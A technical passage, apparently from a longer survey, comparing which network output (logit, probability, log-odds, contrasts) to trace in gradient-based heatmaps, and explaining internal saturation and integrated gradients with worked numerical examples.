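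Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did the same to a real network. They took VGG19, a 19-layer network trained on ImageNet, and added up the values in the top left corner of all the feature maps in its last pooling layer. They multiplied this sum by 10 and added it to every logit. This left the network's probabilities and predictions unchanged, but its Grad-CAM maps for logits moved to the top left corner of the image. In one photograph, the map marked the corner instead of a soccer ball. The map for "maze", which had followed the lines on the grass in the original network, also moved to the corner. A photograph of a dog gave the same result. The probability maps did not change in any of these cases.

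The effect follows from the algebra, so the claim does not rest on the three examples alone. Further training would not remove the shift, because it changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, and training therefore does not correct the added connection. Lerma and Lucas warn that anyone with access to a model repository could plant such a shift, and that users would find it hard to notice. They distinguish this from a network that recognises horses by a watermark. A heatmap that highlights the watermark reveals a real fault in the network, whereas the corner of the image has no special role in VGG19's predictions.

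Lerma and Lucas also question whether anyone intends the logits to be the network's output. If so, training would have to set target values for them, which it never does. Even the loss function that programmers call "softmax cross entropy with logits" applies softmax internally and compares the resulting probabilities with the target. Training therefore determines the differences between logits but not their common level, so two training runs could in principle produce networks with the same probabilities and very different logit heatmaps.

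### Does ordinary training produce such a shift?

One could object that Lerma and Lucas added their shift by hand and that nothing in ordinary training would create one. The arithmetic of training partly supports this. For each example, training corrects every logit in proportion to its class's probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the targets, so the corrections add up to zero.

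In plain gradient descent, the final layer's weights for each class change in proportion to that class's correction multiplied by the values entering the layer. These changes cancel across classes, so the average of the classes' weights stays at its initial value. That value is usually close to zero, because the initial weights are small random numbers that largely cancel when averaged over many classes. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, moves the average closer to zero. With optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the change in each weight separately, the changes cancel only approximately. Changes in the earlier layers can also still affect the average logit.

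If the average logit stays near zero, tracing one logit is almost the same as tracing that logit minus the average. If gradient descent had started the small classifier at zero weights and reached the same probabilities, the gradients of its three logits would add up to zero, and the gradient of logit A would be (1.33, −0.67, 0.33) instead of (2, 0, 1). The reply therefore justifies tracing a logit by making it a comparison with the average class.

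Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, report a result that fits this account. They repeated a 2022 study by Wang and Wang with a VGG-16 network they had trained further to recognise 200 bird species. On the four photographs they show, subtracting the average of the other classes' Grad-CAM maps left the logit maps almost unchanged, as would happen if the average were close to zero. The result is not conclusive, because the rescaled pictures would also look alike if the average were large but had the same pattern as the map itself.

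Srinivas and Fleuret give a different explanation of why logit gradients look sensible. They treat the exponential of a class's logit as an estimate, up to a constant factor, of how common an image is among images of that class. On this reading, the logit's gradient points towards images more typical of the class. The softmax probabilities do not depend on how well this implicit estimate matches real images, but if training happens to produce a good match, the gradient will follow the features of real objects.

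To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, in four ways: with ordinary training, with a penalty that improved the match with real images (score matching), with a penalty that worsened that match, and with a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels with the lowest scores with the image's mean value and measured how well the network still classified the images. Gradients from the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty were best at finding pixels that the network did not need, and gradients from the network trained to worsen the match were worst.

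The gradients of the second and fourth networks also explained the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. This supports the link between gradients and typical images, but it is a problem for anyone who uses a logit gradient to find out what one particular network relied on. The account is also incomplete for ordinary networks. The ordinarily trained network scored noisy images as more typical than real ones, and Srinivas and Fleuret only conjecture that ordinary training produces any match because it may implicitly keep gradients small. They advise against using logit gradients unless the network was trained with one of the two helpful penalties, which reduced accuracy from 78.0 per cent to 72.2 per cent in one case and 76.6 per cent in the other.

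### Log-probability and log-odds

An output that depends only on the probabilities is immune to the shift. The obvious candidate is the logarithm of the probability, which many programs already compute as part of the training loss. *AllenNLP Interpret*, a toolkit for language models, is an early example: *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019) describes heatmaps that trace the loss on the model's own prediction, which for a classifier is the negative log-probability. But taking the logarithm removes only one of the two factors in the softmax gradient:

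grad (log pc) = (1 − pc) · (grad zc − sum over the other classes k of qk · grad zk)

As before, qk is rival k's share of the probability not assigned to class c. The factor pc is gone, which helps when class c is very unlikely, but the factor 1 − pc remains and still approaches zero as pc approaches 1. The rounding error also remains, because the derivative of log pc with respect to the class's own logit is 1 − pc. Srinivas and Fleuret add that when the loss gradient is this small, random noise left over from training can easily dominate it.

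Lerma and Lucas tried the log-probability with Grad-CAM and in most cases saw no noticeable difference from the probability. This is because, for a single input, the two gradients differ only by the factor pc, which rescaling the heatmap removes. Lerma and Lucas did see a difference with a method that adds up gradients from many inputs, where pc varies from one input to the next.

The log-odds, log(pc/(1 − pc)), removes both factors. Its derivative with respect to pc is 1/(pc · (1 − pc)), which exactly cancels the factor that made the scores shrink:

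grad (log-odds of c) = grad zc − sum over the other classes k of qk · grad zk

The table compares the four outputs for "tiger" at (5, 0, 1) in the original classifier and in the version with 2·x1 subtracted from every logit. Each triple gives the scores for stripes, spots and fur.

| Output traced | Original classifier | Shifted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | (1.2, −0.91, 0.17) × 10⁻⁴ | (1.2, −0.91, 0.17) × 10⁻⁴ |
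| Log-probability | (1.2, −0.91, 0.17) × 10⁻⁴ | (1.2, −0.91, 0.17) × 10⁻⁴ |
| Logit | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Log-odds | (2, −1.46, 0.27) | (2, −1.46, 0.27) |

Only the log-odds gives scores that have an ordinary size and do not change with the shift. Its scores for spots and fur follow from how the rival classes split the remaining probability, with 73 per cent going to the leopard and 27 per cent to "no animal".

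A program must not compute the log-odds from the probability, because the result is infinite once the probability rounds to 1. The stable method works from the logits:

log-odds of c = zc − log(sum over the other classes k of exp(zk))

To compute the log-odds of class c, the program sets aside that class's logit and subtracts the largest remaining logit from each of the remaining ones. It exponentiates the results, adds them, takes the logarithm and adds the largest remaining logit back, then subtracts the total from the logit of class c. At (10, 0, 1), the other classes' logits are 1 and 0. Subtracting 1 gives 0 and −1, whose exponentials add up to 1.368. The logarithm of that is 0.313, and adding 1 back gives 1.313, so the log-odds is 21 − 1.313 = 19.687. The backward pass starts with 1 at logit A, −0.73 at logit B and −0.27 at logit C, and returns (2, −1.46, 0.27). The method also works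 at (60, 0, 1), where all three scores for the probability had rounded to zero, because it compares the other classes' logits only with each other. Like any other output, the log-odds needs one backward pass.

Like the probability gradient, the log-odds gradient near certainty has a direction that depends on how the negligible remaining probability is divided among the other classes. At (10, 0, 3) the score for fur falls to 0.05. An output that is unaffected by the shift can also still be manipulated in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny but rapid oscillation to the loss hardly changes its value but can change its gradient a great deal. An oscillation with an amplitude of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 and its slope by up to 10. The log-odds is equally vulnerable to this manipulation.

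### Contrasts between image classes

The gradient of the log-odds is a contrast between the class's own gradient and a weighted average of the other classes' gradients, which is subtracted from it. Wang and Wang proposed the same formula under the name "weighted contrast". Other contrasts use different weights. Subtracting only the runner-up's logit gives (2, −2, 0) for the tiger at (5, 0, 1), where fur scores zero because the leopard has fur too. Subtracting the logit of "no animal" instead gives (2, 0, 1). The original classifier fixes that logit at zero, so the tiger's logit alone gives the same scores, which looked reasonable only because they were already a contrast with "no animal".

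Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean over all classes when DeepLIFT traces the layer before a softmax, because subtracting a fixed amount from every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. The same property undermines the logit. For the tiger, subtracting the mean gives (1.33, −0.67, 0.33). This removes any shift common to all the logits, including the one that Lerma and Lucas built into VGG19. But in a network with a thousand classes, the mean is taken mostly over classes that nobody would confuse with the right answer, so features that the right class shares with its closest rivals remain in the map.

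Eriksson and colleagues compared the plain logit with the mean, runner-up and weighted contrasts on nine ImageNet networks. They moved each pixel up or down according to the sign of its score, by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes based on the logit or mean contrast raised the class's logit, while changes based on the runner-up or weighted contrast raised its probability and the network's accuracy. This confirms that the mean contrast behaves much like the plain logit in a large network. It doesn't show which output explains the network better, because a gradient by definition points in the direction that raises its own output fastest.

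Their second experiment used the bird network and blurred everything except the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as positive. They measured each of the two most likely species' share of the pair's combined probability. For the most likely species, the share rose from 0.712 to 0.747 with the logit map and to 0.858 with the weighted contrast. For the runner-up, it rose from 0.288 to 0.461 and 0.759, respectively. Both maps kept the same number of pixels, so the contrast's higher shares did not come from showing more of the image. The weighted contrast also produced nearly complementary maps for the two species, whereas the logit maps highlighted much the same areas for both. In one photograph, the contrast highlighted a few spots of background, a sign that the network might be using something other than the bird.

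The bird experiment supports using contrasts when a user wants to know what separates two similar classes. It gives little evidence about nearly certain predictions, because Eriksson and colleagues chose images on which the runner-up had a probability above 0.1. They obtained the weighted contrast by tracing the probability, which gives the right proportions on such images but would fail once the probability rounded to 1. The stable formula for the log-odds would extend their method to confident predictions.

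Contrasts help with other backward methods too. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), layer-wise relevance propagation, which has its own backward rules, produced the same heatmap for "zebra" and "elephant" on an image containing both animals. Contrastive versions of the method marked only the zebra for "zebra".

According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions*, the difference between tracing logits and tracing probabilities narrows as the number of classes grows. The formula for the gradient suggests that this depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. If it is spread over many classes, the weighted average of the rivals' gradients resembles the mean over all classes and may be close to zero. If one rival has most of it, as in the bird photographs, the other classes hardly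 matter, however many there are.

### Contrasts between words

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and each choice involves grammar, meaning and style. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that an explanation of a single token mixes all these decisions. In their example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". When Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", "dog" stood out. When they asked why it chose "barking" instead of "walking", "stop" did.

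The contrastive method subtracts the model's output for an alternative token, called the foil, from its output for the target token, then takes the gradient of the difference with respect to each input token's embedding. Each input token's score is either the sum of the gradient's absolute values or the gradient's dot product with the embedding. If the outputs are logits, the difference equals log(p_target/p_foil), so adding the same function to every logit has no effect and the gradient does not vanish near certainty. Adding that function would not change the difference between two probabilities either, but the gradient of that difference would vanish near certainty.

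Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" is the reason for choosing "themselves" over "herself", so a good explanation should give it a high score. They used 12 types of sentence pair and two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). Overall, contrastive scores identified the relevant word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the relevant word and the prediction.

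They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with gradient times input and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. The improvement is small, and the test suits contrastive explanations because the students always saw both words. The grammar test is stronger evidence because the rules of English determine the right answer independently of the method.

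The user has to choose the foil, and different foils give different explanations. To see whether the differences were systematic, Yin and Neubig used the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils for common target words and grouped the foils with similar scores. When the target was "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself", so the model seems to use the same parts of the context to rule out all the feminine pronouns. Such groups could reduce thousands of possible contrasts to a manageable number, but both models tested are small by current standards.

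### Adding the log-probability to the logit

Cai calls his sum of the logit and the log-probability ReST, short for Residual Softmax Target-Class, and intends it to combine the advantages of the logit and the probability:

ReST = zc + log pc

grad ReST = grad zc + (1 − pc) · (grad zc − sum over the other classes k of qk · grad zk)

The first term keeps the gradient from vanishing, and the second suppresses regions that also support rival classes. Cai illustrates each advantage with one photograph. In the axolotl photograph, the ReST map highlighted the animal, as the logit map did. In the photograph of the tiger cat and the boxer dog, the ReST map for "tiger cat" left out the dog, as the probability map did.

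The two advantages do not occur together, because the second term contains the factor 1 − pc. At (5, 0, 1) the ReST scores for the tiger are (2.0001, −0.0001, 1.0000), almost the same as the logit's. If the network had been nearly certain of "tiger cat", the ReST map would have highlighted the dog, as the logit map did. The shift objection also applies fully to ReST, at any level of confidence, because the logit in the sum changes with g. In the shifted classifier the ReST scores are (0.0001, −0.0001, 1.0000), and stripes again appear to have almost no influence. In the altered VGG19, a ReST map would move to the top left corner like the logit map.

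Cai compared the three outputs using Grad-CAM on ResNet-18. Some measures multiply the image by the heatmap to keep only the highlighted parts visible, or by the heatmap's complement to hide them. Coherency measures how similar the heatmap stays when Grad-CAM runs again on the highlighted parts alone. Complexity is the heatmap's overall brightness. The combined score is a harmonic mean of coherency, low complexity and how well the highlighted parts preserve the probability.

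| Measure | Better if | Logit | Probability | ReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability, highlighted parts only (%) | lower | 30.20 | 32.55 | 18.71 |
| Images whose probability rises, highlighted parts only (%) | higher | 23.72 | 21.41 | 33.92 |
| Average fall in probability, highlighted parts removed (%) | higher | 42.20 | 38.89 | 51.90 |
| Coherency | higher | 95.93 | 96.23 | 97.65 |
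| Complexity | lower | 27.58 | 28.87 | 38.68 |
| Combined score | higher | 77.80 | 76.38 | 77.22 |

ReST leads on four of the six measures, but the plain logit has the best combined score. The ReST maps were much brighter, which can account for part of their lead. A brighter map leaves more of the image visible for the first two measures and removes more of it for the third. Cai warns that a map that highlights nearly everything gets almost perfect results on the first two measures and on coherency without explaining anything.

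The size of the lead is also puzzling. The logit and ReST maps are the same for images with a probability near 1, so the gap of more than 11 points in the first row must come from less certain images or from another difference between the runs. The ReST figures are identical to those Cai reports elsewhere for ShapleyCAM, his extension of Grad-CAM. His figures for Grad-CAM with ReST are slightly different, for example 18.73 instead of 18.71. The mix-up is too small to change the ranking, but the comparison only weakly supports ReST.

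### Matching the output to the method

For methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, Lerma and Lucas suggest tracing the logit. For methods that add up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, such as integrated gradients, they prefer the probability, because the path also passes through inputs where the probability is still changing. They mention the log-probability as a third option that deserves more testing.

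Their advice for Grad-CAM risks a shift to avoid vanishing scores. They did not consider the log-odds, which avoids both problems with almost no extra computation and is a reasonable default when the user has no particular alternative class in mind. A doctor who wants to know why a program diagnosed pneumonia rather than bronchitis should instead trace the difference between those two logits, because the log-odds would mix in every other disease on the program's list. The plain logit remains usable in a network from a trusted source with ordinary training, as long as the user reads the heatmap as a rough comparison with the average class.

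Inseq traces the probability by default, which is a poor choice for language models because they assign many tokens a probability near 1. The toolkit accepts custom targets, so a user can instead trace the log-odds or the difference between two tokens' logits.

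## Saturation inside the network

Tracing the log-odds undoes the flattening that softmax causes, but it does nothing about a plateau lower down in the network. Suppose the small classifier detected stripes with a unit that reaches its maximum once there are enough of them:

zA = 10·min(1, x1) + x3

At the input (5, 0, 1), the logits are 11, 1 and 0, as in the original classifier, so the probabilities are also the same. But min(1, x1) stops rising at x1 = 1, so a small change in the stripes no longer affects logit A. The gradient of the log-odds changes from (2, −1.46, 0.27) to (0, −1.46, 0.27). Tracing the logit, the probability or a contrast with the leopard also gives stripes a score of zero. Yet without stripes, the logits would be 1, 1 and 0, and the classifier could not tell a tiger from a leopard.

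This is internal saturation, in which units or layers before the final softmax have reached a plateau.

### Two small plateaus

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the simplest example, a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

When x is 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and f is 0. Increasing x lowers the ReLU's output until it reaches 0 at x = 1, and f stays at 1 from there. At x = 2 the ReLU's input is −1, so the backward pass stops at the ReLU, and both the gradient and gradient times input are exactly zero. But x is the only input, so it is entirely responsible for the output being 1 rather than 0.

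A network from Shrikumar and colleagues has two inputs:

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

With both inputs at 0, the ReLU is on and the output is 0. Setting either input to 1 turns the ReLU off, so the output is 1 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). At (1, 1) the ReLU's input is −1, so the output's gradient with respect to each input is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues observe that a unit can carry meaningful information even where its gradient is zero; here, the output is 1 because the ReLU is off.

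Redundancy occurs when either of two inputs alone would be enough to produce the output. For example, a photograph of a tiger might show stripes on both the flank and the tail, when either would be enough for the label. Redundancy is harder to detect than a plateau in a single input. Setting x to 0 in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) lowers the output to 0, which shows that x matters. But if x1 and x2 are both 1 in min(1, x1 + x2), setting only one of them to 0 leaves the output at 1, so redundancy also misleads methods that remove one input at a time. It can arise in the attention layers of language models too.

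Many plateaus still slope slightly. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − exp(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. At that point, gradient times input would credit x with about 3 per cent of the rise it caused.

Grad-CAM can have the same problem, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A-FMI*. Whether it does depends on the network, because Grad-CAM differentiates only the layers above the last feature maps. In VGG19 those layers contain ReLUs, which can saturate. A ResNet only averages its last feature maps and applies one linear layer, so the derivatives of its logits with respect to those maps are constants. Saturation in the layers below can still affect its pixel gradients.

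### Dimming photographs

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested how common saturation is in a trained network. They dimmed thirty randomly chosen ImageNet photographs from full brightness to black by multiplying every pixel value by the same factor, and recorded the probability that GoogleNet, a 22-layer classifier, gave to the original image's top class. This probability levelled off as brightness increased for all thirty images, and for most of them it did so at about 20 per cent brightness.

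Softmax could not explain this saturation, because some curves flattened at probabilities well below 1 and the logits flattened too. In the middle layers, the difference between the activations for the dimmed image and for the original also levelled off. This was surprising because saturation was known to hinder training, yet GoogleNet was accurate. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that the gradients of important features flatten only after the network has learned those features well, but they did not test this.

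One photograph used by Sundararajan and colleagues shows a reflex camera, which the network recognised with a probability of 0.994. Most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network was using those areas, the researchers blacked them out. The probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so they concluded that the gradient was a poor guide to what the network used. In dimmed versions of the photograph, the highest gradients fell on the camera itself. This led them to propose integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients from all the brightness levels.

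The test shows that the label did not depend on the highlighted areas, but they may still have affected the result, since blacking them out nearly doubled the odds in favour of "reflex camera", from about 159 to 1 to about 291 to 1. The heatmap used absolute values, so it could not show whether a pixel counted for or against the label. It also traced the probability, and at 0.994 softmax alone makes the gradient about 40 times smaller than at 0.5. The camera image therefore mixes output saturation with internal saturation, and the flat logits are better evidence of internal saturation.

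Even a flat logit does not mean that the gradient is zero. By the chain rule, the rate at which the logit z changes with the brightness factor α is

dz/dα = sum over inputs i of xi · ∂z/∂xi

where xi is the original pixel value and the derivatives come from the dimmed image. The sum can be zero because every term is zero or because large positive and negative terms cancel. Take the function min(1, x1) + x2 − x3 at (2, 1, 1). As the input dims, x2 and x3 cancel, so the output stays at 1 until the brightness falls below one half. The gradient at full brightness is (0, 1, −1). A heatmap of absolute values would show x2 and x3 at full strength and x1 not at all, although x2 and x3 together add nothing to the output. This is how internal saturation can produce a misleading heatmap instead of a blank one. *IG2* (2024) describes the general case: on a flat stretch, the gradient and the path point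 in different directions.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found this pattern when they traced logits in three other networks. They faded in 2,500 ImageNet images from a uniform baseline. On average, the logit had made 90 per cent of its total rise by 28 per cent of the way to the full image in Inception-v3, 38 per cent in ResNet-50 and 49 per cent in VGG-19. In the example they plot, the gradient was largest while the logit was rising but stayed well above zero after the logit levelled off.

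Saturation is therefore common in image networks, but its extent varies. On average, VGG-19's logits took three quarters of the brightness range to make 99 per cent of their rise. These figures come from convolutional image networks, so they may not apply to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Dimming is also a limited test, because it changes every pixel together and preserves the image's pattern. A flat curve could mean that the network has more evidence than it needs, or that it has learned to ignore brightness.

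### Other causes of small or noisy gradients

An input can have a zero gradient because the network has saturated or because the network ignores that input. If a network computed min(1, x1 + x2) and ignored a third input, all three gradients at (1, 1, 1) would be zero. The gradients distinguish the ignored input only where the network is not saturated, such as at (0.2, 0.2, 1), where they are 1, 1 and 0. A remedy for saturation cannot simply enlarge small gradients, because it would also enlarge the gradients of ignored inputs.

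Saturation at the output is easier to rule out than saturation inside the network. If the scores are tiny when computed for the probability but normal when computed for the log-odds, softmax was shrinking them. An input whose score is still close to zero for the log-odds is either irrelevant or affected by saturation inside the network.

Internal saturation concerns one input to a trained network, so it is a separate problem from the vanishing gradients that slow training. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which in a deep network is a product of many slopes. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so ten sigmoid layers can shrink the gradient by a factor of about a million. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, found that random starting weights can drive the top hidden layer of a sigmoid network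 into saturation. The saturated units can recover by themselves, but slowly, which explains some of the periods when training stalls. Better starting weights and the switch from sigmoids to ReLUs made deep networks easier to train, but they do not prevent internal saturation, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows.

Gradients can also be large but erratic. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a single ReLU that switches on when x exceeds 10. Its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, while its output barely changes. A deep network has a vast number of these points, and a tiny change to an image can cross many of them. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that gradients increasingly resemble white noise as ordinary feedforward networks get deeper. The effect is much weaker in ResNets, whose skip connections add a layer's input directly to its output.

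Averaging helps to tell these "shattered" gradients from saturated ones. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients, which evens out erratic changes. But it does not help on a wide plateau. For example, at x = 2, noise of about 0.1 leaves every copy on the flat part of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), so the average gradient is still zero.

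Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that researchers had designed many methods to correct saturation or abrupt gradient changes without verifying that either causes noisy heatmaps. They proposed instead that heatmaps are noisy because networks do not filter out irrelevant features. If a patch of background produces positive sums, the ReLUs pass its values forward and its derivatives back, so the background appears in the heatmap.

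To test this, they put a patch of random pixels over the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The network trained on these images was about as accurate as before, but its gradients were clearly non-zero on the patch, even though the patch carried no information about the class. In a second experiment, they blanked out parts of the middle layers for 100 images. Blanking the object reduced the correct class's lead over the next-highest class more than blanking the background did. But when they inspected the feature maps by eye, object and background seemed to be retained about equally often. They left it to others to measure this.

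The random patch shows that a bright region in a heatmap need not be useful for the task. The heatmap may still describe the network correctly, because if the network really responds to the patch, the gradient there should be non-zero. Kim and colleagues also caution that some noise may not come from irrelevant features. Their account is compatible with saturation, which explains why important pixels are dark but not why the background is bright.

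Some of the noise reflects the particular training run. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 from different random starting weights. All reached 87 to 89 per cent accuracy on ten ImageNet classes, but the variation in their logit gradients was about 70 per cent larger than the average gradient. The noise was worse in VGG19 and the deeper ResNet-101. Its size did not depend on how well the networks predicted an image, so extreme confidence does not explain it. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it remains uncertain whether the noise in a single network's heatmap reflects features the model has learned or a limitation of the method.

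### Is a zero gradient an error?

In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an influence score should measure how much a part of the input accounts for the output. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it with what would have happened without the cause, so the score needs a baseline to represent absence. This leads to a rule they call Sensitivity(a): if an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the two outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient breaks this rule. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero.

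Whether a score of zero is acceptable depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5, the output does not change, so zero is acceptable. The rule also does not cover redundancy. In min(1, x1 + x2), the input (1, 1) differs from a baseline of (0, 0) in two features, so the rule does not apply. The input differs from a baseline of (0, 1) only in x1, but the outputs are equal, so the rule again does not apply. A stronger requirement, completeness, rules out the two zero scores. Under completeness, the scores must add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 1 for the baseline (0, 0). Completeness does not determine how to divide the 1 between the two inputs, though an equal split is natural because they play the same role.

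Defenders of the gradient can reply that zero is the correct sensitivity at x = 2, because a small change in x there has no effect on the output. This reply relies on the distinction that Ancona and colleagues draw between sensitivity and contribution. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the two quantities have different units. For a model that predicts house prices from floor area, sensitivity is in pounds per square metre and contribution is in pounds, so a sensitivity of zero cannot contradict a large contribution.

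*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) calls plain gradients unsuitable for measuring individual contributions, but contribution scores are also unsuitable for measuring sensitivity. For example, the function |x − 1| equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so relative to a baseline of 0, the contribution of x at 2 is zero, although the slope there is 1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, their scores cannot guarantee a better-than-random guess at whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output near the input. The gradient can reliably predict this if the change is small enough. The paper cites a study of clinical trials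 that took contribution scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's result. The theorem undermines that inference.

A zero gradient on a plateau correctly measures sensitivity, but it is a mistake to read it as a contribution. A doctor who wants to know which parts of an X-ray led to a diagnosis needs contributions. So does an insurer who has to explain how a customer's details add up to a premium, and completeness also matters for the insurer.

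A rejected loan applicant who asks what to change needs to know how the model's output responds to changes of a realistic size. The gradient measures only the response to tiny changes, so it may be zero even though a larger change would reverse the decision. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs to measure the effect of larger changes.

To judge whether a network relies on a watermark in X-rays, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether its output responds to small changes in the watermark. This check can fail when an X-ray contains both the watermark and signs of disease, and either would be enough for a diagnosis. The network then behaves like min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), so the gradient with respect to the watermark is zero. Yet the same network would diagnose the disease in a healthy patient whose X-ray carried the watermark.

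## Integrated gradients and other averages along a path

The output is still changing between "no stripes" and the plateau, so the gradients there would show what the stripes contributed. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2016, captures them by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

### The formula

Let F be the output to trace, x the input and b the baseline. A number α between 0 and 1 marks the position on the line, so that α = 0 is the baseline and α = 1 is the input. The score of input i is

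IGi = (xi − bi) · integral from α = 0 to 1 of ∂F/∂xi at the point b + α·(x − b)

The integral is the average of the derivative along the line. The score therefore differs from gradient times input in two ways. It uses the average derivative instead of the derivative at the input, and the input's distance from the baseline instead of the input's value.

A program approximates the integral by taking m equal steps and averaging the gradients at the end of each:

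IGi ≈ (xi − bi) · (1/m) · sum over k = 1 to m of ∂F/∂xi at the point b + (k/m)·(x − b)

Each step needs one forward and one backward pass. The network itself stays as it is.

The scores satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to F(x) − F(b). To prove this, let g(α) be the output at position α. The chain rule gives its slope:

dg/dα = sum over inputs i of (xi − bi) · ∂F/∂xi

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which equals F(x) − F(b). The slope of a network with ReLUs jumps wherever one of them switches on or off, but the output has no jumps. The proof therefore applies to each stretch between two switches, and the changes add up to F(x) − F(b).

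### Worked examples

For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the point at position α is (α, α) and the sum inside the function is 2α. Both derivatives are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so both average 0.5 along the line. Each input gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the change in output, which is 1. A third input that the function ignored would get a score of 0, because its derivative is zero everywhere on the line. Integrated gradients can therefore distinguish an ignored input from a saturated one, whereas the gradient at (1, 1, 1) is zero for all three inputs.

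The small classifier at (5, 0, 1) shows how averaging along the path works when the output is saturated. With a baseline of zeros, the point at position α is (5α, 0, α) and the logits are 11α, α and 0. The derivative of the tiger's probability is 2·pA·(1 − pA) with respect to stripes and pA·pC with respect to fur. The derivative for stripes is 0.44 at the baseline, rises to about 0.5, falls to 0.02 by the halfway point and ends at 0.00012. Its average is 0.127, and multiplying that by the input of 5 gives a score of 0.637. The average for fur is 0.029.

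The same method also handles internal saturation. The table includes a version of the classifier whose stripe detector reaches a plateau, zA = 10·min(1, x1) + x3, with the log-odds as the output. The detector stops responding a fifth of the way along the line, but its response up to that point is enough to give stripes their full contribution of 10.

| At (5, 0, 1), baseline (0, 0, 0) | x1 (stripes) | x2 (spots) | x3 (fur) | Sum | Change in output |
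|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, gradient times input | 0.00062 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.0006 | 0.667 |
| Probability, integrated gradients | 0.637 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Log-odds with plateau, gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 10.38 |
| Log-odds with plateau, integrated gradients | 10 | 0 | 0.38 | 10.38 | 10.38 |

Spots had a negative score in the plain gradient of the probability, because adding some would make "leopard" more likely. With integrated gradients they get zero, because neither the input nor the baseline has spots, so the factor (x2 − b2) is zero whatever the derivatives are. A feature that is the same in both cannot account for the change in output.

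Rounding also distorts the scores much less than before. At (10, 0, 1), the 32-bit gradient of the probability gave stripes a score of zero. Integrated gradients uses the same faulty gradient at the end of the line, but that gradient is so small that it hardly affects the average.

### The axioms

In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients by rules that they say any attribution method should obey. One is Sensitivity(a), which the plain gradient breaks. Integrated gradients satisfies it because of completeness. If the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, every other feature scores zero, so that feature gets the whole change in output.

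The other main axiom behind integrated gradients is implementation invariance. Two networks that produce the same output for every possible input must have identical scores, however different their weights and layers are. Training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function, and it would be odd if the explanation depended on which weights it found. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because it uses only the derivatives of F, which are the same for both networks.

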